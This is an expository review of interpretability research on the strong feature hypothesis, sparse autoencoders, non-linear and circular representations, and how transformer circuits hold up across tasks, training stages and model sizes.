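A program that repeats a step ten times keeps count of the repetitions. The count matters to the computation but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. Smith sees no reason why a transformer could not contain such a variable, and its purpose would be hard to infer from a list of the texts that activate it.

He names no confirmed case, but the model that adds modulo 113 comes close. At frequency 14, its variable cos(w₁₄(a + b)) is highest when the sum is 0, next highest at 8 and 105, and then at 16 and 97. Someone who saw only those sums would struggle to guess what the variable does, although its role in the algorithm is exact. This is a good argument against monosemanticity but not against the strong version, because a counter can also have a direction.

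Smith's second example is a network that represents coloured shapes by adding a direction for the colour to a direction for the shape. Three colours and three shapes take six directions, but an SAE with more features could learn the nine combinations instead. The usual training penalty is lower for the combinations because it increases with total activation. Suppose the six directions have length 1 and are at right angles. Separate features for red and circle reconstruct a red circle exactly with a value of 1 each, for a total activation of 2. A single feature for red circles, pointing halfway between the two directions, does the same with an activation of √2, or about 1.41.

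With ten colours and ten shapes, the list would have 100 entries where 20 would do. In the extreme case, an SAE could learn one feature for every example in its training data. A longer list can therefore reconstruct more of the activity while obscuring how the network builds it. This is an argument against trying to understand a model by extending the list. It doesn't count against the strong hypothesis, because the network in this example does compute with directions.

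### Knowledge without a feature

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit from tacit representation. A system represents something explicitly if one of its parts stands for it, as a spreadsheet cell stands for a number. It represents something tacitly if it behaves accordingly but has no such part. Suppose a chess player looks up a stored rule for how knights move. The player must still apply the rule. If applying each rule required looking up another, the process would never end, so at some point the player must be able to act without looking up a rule.

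Smith applies this to AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. If the program chooses a move because of a search 200 moves deep, it stores the decision somewhere but may not store the reasons anywhere.

The induction circuit is a smaller example. The residual stream contains the tokens and the records that the circuit matches, but the rule of induction exists only in the matrices of the two heads. A complete list of the model's features would therefore leave out that rule.

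Whether this contradicts the strong version depends on what that version claims. In the discussion below the essay, Smith took the strong version to imply that any mechanism can usefully be broken down into directions with specific functions. The induction circuit can be broken down this way, since each head reads some directions and writes others. A tree search might not be, but Smith would be surprised to find one in the weights of a language model. Tacit knowledge is thus common even in small circuits, but it refutes only the idea that a list of features is a full description.

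### Objections and a later verdict

One reader objected that existing techniques can't tell whether the strong hypothesis is false or is true but with directions people can't interpret. Smith replied that a structure with a clear function that couldn't be described in terms of directions would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. Another reader suggested that MLP layers are such a structure, because they are nonlinear. Smith answered that the toy models treat MLP layers as approximate operations on directions, with everything else acting as noise. He agreed that researchers should have been more suspicious of this idea.

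The reader who raised the first objection had also found, with colleagues, that adding a direction often failed to steer a model towards the intended concept. The reader took this as weak evidence against the strong hypothesis. I agree that it is weak, because results can depend heavily on choosing the right variable, as they did with the Othello model.

Smith also argued that the strong hypothesis predicts a true set of features that a large enough, well-tuned SAE should converge on. He said he knew of no evidence for such a set, even in toy models.

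In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that its title should have called the strong hypothesis wrong. He had come to think that one argument had probably always refuted versions that include monosemanticity. The argument is that if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, one still has to explain how the feature understands the concept. He considers it more defensible to say that directions are the main format of a model's internal activity, whatever they mean, though he doubts this too. The argument concerns what a label explains, not how the model stores a variable, so it does not apply to this claim.

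### Variables that need more than one dimension

The best-known exceptions to the strong version are circles. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 small arranges the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in circles. On an ideal circle, the coordinates of a day are

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

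where k runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. One could call these two features, so Engels and colleagues set a condition. A variable with several dimensions is reducible if some shift and rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that are never active together. Latitude and longitude may be independent. Breeds of dog could each have their own direction, with only one active at a time.

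A circle satisfies neither condition. If a day's first coordinate is 0.62, the day is Tuesday or Sunday and the second coordinate is 0.78 or −0.78. Knowing one coordinate therefore narrows down the other, and rotating the axes does not change this. Real data are less tidy, so the researchers measured how close each candidate came to being reducible. The days of the week were further from reducible than typical groups of SAE features.

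The researchers found the circles by grouping SAE features whose decoder vectors point in similar directions. Because training penalises activations, an SAE tends to cover a circle with many features that each respond to a small part of it.

Interventions showed that two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, use these circles to calculate with days and months. For GPT-2 small, the only evidence is the circular shape. The best causal evidence in a small model comes from addition modulo 113, where the model needs the circle for each key frequency.

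These results refute the claim that every variable is a single direction. They do not refute a broader claim about linear structure, because each circle lies in a flat, two-dimensional part of the activity. Engels and colleagues accept this and propose that a layer's activity is

x = Σᵢ Vᵢ fᵢ

where each fᵢ is a short list of numbers and the matrix Vᵢ gives it a place in the layer. The strong version survives in this form. It may even survive in Smith's original form, if nearly all variables need only one number.

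Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found an exception to the broader form as well. Small recurrent networks stored the position of a token in a sequence by the size of its contribution. In a simplified case, two tokens s₁ and s₂ can each be +1 or −1, and the network stores

h = s₁ + ½s₂

| First token | Second token | h |
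|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1.5 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.5 |

The second token is +1 at 1.5 and −0.5 but −1 at the other two values, so no single cutoff on h separates the cases. The network has to identify the first token and subtract it before it can read the second. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion.

Networks with 48 or 64 units learned only this method, while those with 128 or more stored each position in its own linear subspace. The result contradicts the strong feature hypothesis for the smallest networks, but it does not show that transformers behave the same way.

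### What autoencoders leave unexplained

SAEs always fail to reconstruct some of a layer's activity. In Pythia-70M, deleting the part they missed in the residual stream severely disrupted verb agreement, so the model evidently uses it. Supporters of the strong hypothesis can attribute this part to directions too rare for the SAE to have learned, while critics can attribute it to structure not made of single directions.

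In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) showed how these explanations can combine. When they trained SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as more features divided the circle into smaller arcs. An SAE might therefore use features on a common circle instead of learning rare variables.

Suppose a circle is active on 10% of tokens, and one more feature lowers the SAE's loss on those tokens by 0.02, which lowers the average loss over all tokens by 0.002. If the feature instead represented a variable active on 0.1% of tokens, and missing that variable adds 1 to the loss each time, the average loss would fall by at most 0.001. Dividing the circle further therefore lowers the loss more.

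Michaud and colleagues made this precise by assuming that the i-th most common variable occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that n features reduce the loss on a variable to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the gains from dividing common variables fall off slowly, and the number of variables found by an SAE with N features grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, an SAE ten times as large would find only about 6.3 times as many variables. In a simulation where only the most common variable could absorb features this way, an SAE with 100 million features found 3 million variables.

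It is unknown whether this happens in real models. When the points varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped dividing the circle early, and real variables may behave that way. The unexplained activity therefore can't be used to tell which of the two versions is correct, since even a large amount of it could consist entirely of rare directions.

### Trained autoencoders against random ones

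If SAEs find a model's real features, they should do much better than SAEs whose features are partly random. Before testing this, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tried SAEs on artificial data for which the strong version is true by construction. Each example was a sum of about 20 of 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space. The SAEs had the correct number of features and the correct target for how many should be active.

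When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth, the top-k design, recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore miss most of the true directions even when the data contain nothing else. This weakens Smith's argument, which relies on SAEs failing to converge on one set of features, because that failure may be a limitation of the SAEs.

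For the comparison on real activity, the researchers used mainly the Gemma 2 model with two billion parameters. One baseline kept the decoder's directions at their random starting values, and another did the same with the encoder's. In a third, the soft-frozen decoder, each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees. The rest of each SAE trained normally. These are the scores for one SAE design:

| SAE | Variance explained | Recognising a concept from one feature | Editing one fact without changing others |
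|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On a test similar to EleutherAI's for written feature descriptions, accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the SAE with the soft-frozen decoder. Guessing would score 0.5 at recognising a concept.

Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the baselines match trained SAEs is somewhat too strong, because no single baseline came close on every measure. Across the models and layers they tested, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better at recognising concepts in 21 of the 30 and at editing in 20.

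The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because the SAE still has considerable room to learn. A direction that turns by 37 degrees can reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any chosen direction, whereas two unrelated directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully frozen baselines are harder to dismiss, and their scores show that an SAE can do fairly well on these tests without learning the directions it uses.

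The researchers present their result as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves. The result removes some of the support for the strong version, because the success of SAEs was a large part of the case for it, but does not show that the strong version is false. The weak version depends much less on SAE scores, since researchers have used other methods to find directions, including one that carries nearly all of an attention head's effect on verb agreement in Pythia-1B.

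## How far circuits hold across inputs, tasks and models

Researchers usually trace a circuit for one task in one model, on prompts they wrote for the purpose. These are 14 such cases:

| Task | Model and size | Parts traced | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Two layers, no MLP layers | Attention heads | Reading the weights, ablation |
| Adding modulo 113 | One layer, 227,000 parameters | Frequencies | Deleting frequencies |
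| Choosing the right name | GPT-2 small, 120 million | Attention heads | Path patching, mean ablation |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 small | Heads and MLP layers | Path patching |
| Matching a verb to its subject | Pythia-70M | SAE features | Ablation |
| Closing strings and lists | Sparse models, eight layers | Neurons, channels | Pruning, predicting mistakes |
| Closing parentheses | GPT-2 small and six larger models | Heads and neurons | Strengthening reliable heads |
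| Predicting any next token | One layer, 2.9 million | Virtual weights | Removing the least effective |
| Predicting "her" after "The princess lost" | Four layers, 67 million | Pieces of weight matrices | Random and adversarial masks |
| Naming a function's next argument | Four layers, no MLP layers | Attention heads | Activation patching, ablation |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | GPT-2 small | Heads and MLP layers | Automatic search by patching |
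| Completing an acronym | GPT-2 small | Attention heads | Activation patching, ablation |
| Continuing numbers and months | GPT-2 small | Heads and MLP layers | Ablation |
| Predicting the next character in Shakespeare | Four layers, 216,000 | SAE features | Resampling features |

Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) studied how a model fills in the argument names in a Python docstring, the description at the top of a function. If the definition reads `def move(self, speed, angle, limit)` and the docstring has already described `speed` and `angle`, the name after the next `:param` should be `limit`. An induction head that matched only on `:param` would repeat `speed` or `angle`. In the circuit they found, heads in the earlier layers determine which argument comes next, and heads in the last layer attend to that argument in the definition and copy it.

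After "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't", GPT-2 small should prefer "he" to "she". To do this, it has to carry the name's gender to the last position, and Mathwin and colleagues (2023) traced a preliminary circuit for the task. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied the same task in Pythia models and report that it depends mostly on MLP layers, with little attention-head activity.

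García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) prompted GPT-2 small with phrases such as "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", where the next letter is "O". They found a circuit of eight attention heads. The most important heads attend to the word whose initial comes next, which they find partly by its position, and copy that initial.

Lan, Torr and Barez (2024) compared how GPT-2 small continues sequences of numerals, number words and months. The circuits for the three tasks share a core in which some parts detect the members of a sequence and later parts predict the next member. A circuit found on one kind of sequence worked only partly on the others.

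Researchers automatically drew circuits for any prompt given to the 216,000-parameter character model. They trained SAEs on each layer and removed features one at a time as long as the predictions stayed nearly the same. They replaced each removed feature's values with those from other texts on which the remaining features had similar values, so a circuit could omit whatever the remaining features already implied. In one circuit, a group of features for words ending in "ing" also fired on "phoenix" and "unknit". The researchers predicted that the model would misspell these two words, and it did, ending them in "-ing".

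### One task in several versions

A circuit can match its model well on average and still disagree with it on some prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which the name, year and docstring circuits differed most from the full model. The name and docstring circuits failed even on some ordinary examples of their own tasks. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues tested whether six published circuits preserve the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to them and whether they contain unnecessary parts. Circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand met these criteria, while those found in trained models met them to varying degrees.

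If failures cluster in one kind of prompt, the model may have more than one mechanism for the task. In their study of data-driven circuit discovery, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 versions of four tasks. Some versions of the name task had three people instead of two, for example, or single letters instead of names. The researchers searched for a circuit on each version, always keeping 5% of the model's connections, and then ran it on another version. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit did worse than the other version's own circuit by more than the random variation in the test scores. These are the results for 136 pairs of versions in GPT-2 small and two models with seven to eight billion parameters:

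| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Finding the object in a given box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

In the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs on the name task transferred in both directions, but this result is hard to interpret because some of the model's circuits had a faithfulness near zero even on their own sentences.

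Transfer in only one direction does not establish that there are two mechanisms, because sentences with three people may need everything that sentences with two people need, plus some extra parts. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of two mechanisms, but they are only 5% of the total.

The overlap between two circuits' connections was a poor predictor of whether they would transfer. Researchers usually measure overlap as the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits of 100 connections each that share 70 have an overlap of 70/130, or 0.54. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one, and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer.

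Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts before searching for circuits. They score every connection's effect on each prompt, group prompts with similar scores, and find a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms, which still need testing.

### Different connections, same computation

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found circuits that looked different but performed the same function. They kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were in the training text. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, and the model had to predict the target. They studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. To find the circuits, they used ACDC, an automatic search that removes a connection if the output barely changes without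 it. For each model, they ran ACDC three times on each of four frequency bands and a mixed set, which gave 75 circuits in total.

In Pythia-160M, circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.56, while circuits found on different samples of words from the same band overlapped by 0.59. Changing the sample therefore changed the circuit almost as much as changing the frequency band.

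Some connections appeared in the circuits for only one band, such as rare or common words. Just 1% to 2% of these turned up in all three searches on that band. When the researchers added one band's special connections to those shared by all bands, accuracy on the other bands rose 81% to 97% as much as on the band the connections came from. The special connections were therefore useful, but hardly more useful for their own band than for the others. The connections found in most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in every model except Pythia-70M.

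The small remaining advantage appeared when the researchers replaced ablated connections with values from another prompt, but not when they used averages or zeros. The result with averages is more informative than the one with zeros, because zeros reduced the larger models' performance almost to chance and left little difference to measure.

How the researchers ran the circuits mattered much more. Suppose a head has 100 outgoing connections and the search keeps three. Many studies test such a circuit with the whole head intact, so the other 97 connections keep working. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

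The tests could detect a real difference. In six small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, direct ablation showed that the rules used different parts of the model, and the tests found differences in both the circuits' connections and their behaviour. A smaller study of verb agreement in Pythia gave the same result as the copying task. Neither experiment rules out specialisation at particular token positions or among features inside a head or an MLP layer.

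The apparent conflict with Rai and colleagues arises mostly because the two studies used different tasks. Copying a repeated sequence also transferred in all nine of Rai and colleagues' pairs. Transfer failed when they changed the form of the question, which Bayat Makou and colleagues did not do. But Rai and colleagues estimated random variation from the test prompts alone. Repeated searches can return quite different circuits, so some of the failed transfers could be due to variation between searches.

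One-way transfer also occurred in the copying task. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, while circuits found on common words were 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. Size can't explain the one-way transfers in the other study, where all the circuits were the same size.

### Stability and mistakes in addition

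In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) avoids drawing a line between connections inside and outside a circuit. A "soft circuit" gives every connection e a score,

c(e) = average of [L(model without e) − L(model)]

where L measures performance on the task. To compare two versions of a task, Sun ranks the connections by score in each and calculates the correlation between the rankings. A model is stable on a task if this correlation, averaged over pairs of versions, exceeds a chosen level for every way of dividing up the task that the researcher considers.

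Sun applied this to addition in the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Each number had one to eight digits, which gives 64 versions of the task. If a correlation of 0.4 is enough to link two versions, all 64 form one family. At 0.6, they split into about five families, including one in which the first number is longer and one in which the second is. The model was also more accurate when the longer number came first, and reversing the two lengths sometimes changed its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Sun concludes that the model has not fully learned that the order of the numbers doesn't matter.

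The accuracy gap alone supports this conclusion. The circuits offer a possible explanation, that the model processes the two orders differently internally, but the evidence for it is correlational. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Sun did not test whether the different circuits compute different things.

A ranking also discards the strength of each connection. If three connections have effects of 5, 3 and 1 on one version and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on another, the rank correlation is 1, even though the effects are ten times weaker on the second version. Gemma has more than 79,000 connections in this analysis. If most have effects close to zero, noise could reorder them and lower the correlation even when the important connections stay the same.

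### Consistency and specificity

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) distinguishes two properties one might want from a circuit. A circuit is consistent if the same parts matter from one example of the task to the next, and specific if the task depends on its own circuit more than on the circuits for other tasks.

They tested five models with two to four billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, the name task and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they kept the 10% of parts with the largest estimated effects. The task's circuit then consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of the examples. Consistency is

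reuse = average over examples of (parts shared with the task's circuit / parts in the example's circuit)

Suppose three examples have the circuits {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, E, F}. The task's circuit is {A, B}, and reuse is the average of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, or about 56%.

For specificity, they removed circuits and measured accuracy on 200 new examples:

specificity gap = drop from removing the task's own circuit − average drop from removing the other tasks' circuits

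If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 50 points, and removing the other circuits lowers it by 48 on average, the gap is 2 points.

The researchers did all this twice, once with whole attention heads and MLP layers as the parts and once with single MLP neurons. They estimated effects with both integrated gradients and RelP.

| | Heads and MLP layers | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
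| Median reuse, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, integrated gradients | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and layers were consistent but not specific, and the opposite was true for circuits of neurons. This pattern held whether the researchers ablated parts by replacing them with zeros or with averages. In Gemma 2, circuits of SAE features behaved much like circuits of neurons.

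Much of the circuits' low specificity to individual tasks comes from counting each MLP layer as a single part. Two tasks that use different neurons in the same layer both count as using that layer. In one Llama model, MLP layers are about 4% of all parts but up to 41% of the parts in a circuit. The circuits for all six tasks in that model shared 14 MLP layers and three attention heads. One of those heads attended mostly to the token that marks the start of the text, whatever the task.

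The low reuse of neurons is partly due to the cutoff, which includes a neuron in the task's circuit only if it appears in half of the examples' circuits. If every neuron in the examples' circuits appeared in 40% of the examples, the task's circuit would be empty and the reuse 0%, but two examples would still share about 40% of their neurons. Still, removing the few neurons that passed the cutoff greatly reduced accuracy on most tasks.

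A circuit can be consistent across examples and still be unimportant. On a task about true and false statements, the same heads and layers recurred, but removing them did little more damage than removing a random set of the same size and type.

The circuits depended more on the search method than on the task. For the same task, the two methods found circuits of heads and layers with an average overlap of 0.23. Circuits found with integrated gradients for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

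### Across training and model size

A circuit found at the end of training could depend on when training happened to stop. Tigges and colleagues followed four tasks throughout the training of Pythia models on 300 billion tokens. The tasks were choosing names, pronouns, later years and verbs. In models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance.

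The types of attention head previously found in GPT-2 small appeared at similar points in training across models of different sizes. Most models developed induction heads soon after two billion tokens, and name movers after two to eight billion. Larger models learned faster, but only up to a certain size.

Individual attention heads changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one after 30 billion. Near the end of training, a head that predicts the next item in a series lost that function while another head took it over. The model's performance hardly changed.

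The researchers checked whether the algorithm for the name task had changed by removing the heads responsible for each step and dividing the effect by the effect of removing every head that could contribute to that step. Once the circuit had formed, the ratios stayed fairly steady. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. This is good evidence that the known steps persist when the heads performing them change, but a ratio of 50% means other mechanisms may also contribute.

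The algorithm was similar but not identical across model sizes. Pythia-160M did not use duplicate-token heads, while the larger models did. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of the right name in GPT-2 small, helped in Pythia by lowering the score of the repeated name. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, asks what it means for circuits in two models to do the same thing. Tigges and colleagues count circuits as doing the same thing if heads with the same functions feed into one another in the same order, wherever those heads are. By that standard, most of the name circuit is the same across models.

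Tigges and colleagues found that larger models had larger circuits, and that the set of parts in those circuits changed less during training. The correlation between model size and the number of parts in the circuit ranged from 0.6 for pronouns to 0.9 for years. The results of Bayat Makou and colleagues seem to contradict the finding about stability, since the overlap between repeated searches on the same band fell from 0.80 in Pythia-70M to 0.39 in Pythia-1.4B.

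Most of this conflict probably arises because the two studies compared different parts of the circuits. Tigges and colleagues compared sets of heads and MLP layers, while Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the connections between them. Pythia-70M has 1,324 such connections and Pythia-1.4B has 80,581. Two searches can find the same heads but choose different connections among them. In Pythia-1.4B, the connections that appeared in only one band transferred best to the others, so the lower overlap did not reflect more specialised computation.

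Li and Subramani tracked circuit reuse through the training of OLMo-2-1B. Reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. This decline is compatible with a stable algorithm, because reuse measures whether the same parts matter on every example, not what those parts do. The model's accuracy was also close to chance for most of training, so many of these circuits may not belong to any working method for the task.

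Tigges and colleagues compared only models from one family, trained on the same data, on tasks simple enough for small models. A harder task could allow more than one algorithm, and larger models might then use a different one from the small model.

### Arithmetic and language

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared circuits for ten tasks in five models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Some tasks were purely linguistic, such as verb agreement, and some were purely arithmetic. Others separated the skill from the wording:

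| Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|
| The answer to 2 * 1 + 3 = is | 5 |
| The answer to two times one plus three equals is | five |
| The spelled-out form of 2 * 1 + 3 = is | two times one plus three |
| The first term to calculate in 6 + 2 * 5 is | 2 * 5 |

The circuits for calculating with numerals were similar to those for calculating with number words. Calculating an expression used different circuits from spelling out the same expression. The circuits therefore depended more on the skill than on the vocabulary. Arithmetic circuits generally did badly on linguistic tasks, as did linguistic circuits on arithmetic.

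The researchers also asked the models to find the innermost phrase of a short sentence, which resembles finding the first term to calculate. The circuit for one task did not work on the other, so the models showed no sign of a shared mechanism for nested structure.

Circuit size affected some of the results. When the researchers kept 2.5% of all connections, the spelling circuit in Llama 3.1 8B could also do some arithmetic. In Qwen3-8B, spelling circuits transferred less when the researchers kept only as many connections as the task needed for a faithfulness of 0.85. The researchers suggest that circuits of a fixed size can contain connections that an easy task doesn't need. Some of the smaller models also did badly on tasks in the comparison. Qwen3-1.7B got only 43% of the verbs right, so its verb circuit is weak evidence of how a model handles agreement.

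Li and Subramani found that circuits of heads and MLP layers were not task-specific, even when the tasks were unrelated, which seems to conflict with a separation between arithmetic and language. Both studies used integrated gradients but tested the circuits in opposite ways. Addition and verb agreement could, for example, need the same MLP layer but different heads.

| Test | Addition | Verb agreement |
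|---|---|---|
| Remove the addition circuit | Fails | Fails |
| Run the addition circuit alone | Works | Fails |

Li and Subramani removed circuits (upper row), which revealed the parts that both tasks need. Kisako and colleagues ran circuits alone (lower row), which revealed the parts that only one task needs. They also selected individual connections, which can separate two tasks that use the same layer.

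The ablation methods also contribute to the difference. Li and Subramani set whole parts of the model to zero, which also removes any general text processing those parts do. Kisako and colleagues instead used values from a similar prompt for the same task, which largely preserves that processing.

Addition was also the exception in Li and Subramani's own results. When they removed the heads and layers that belonged to the addition circuit but not to another task's circuit, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining five tasks, removing such parts reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more. Arithmetic circuits may therefore be unusually separate from those of other tasks, and a comparison built around arithmetic could make circuits look more specific than they are for most tasks.
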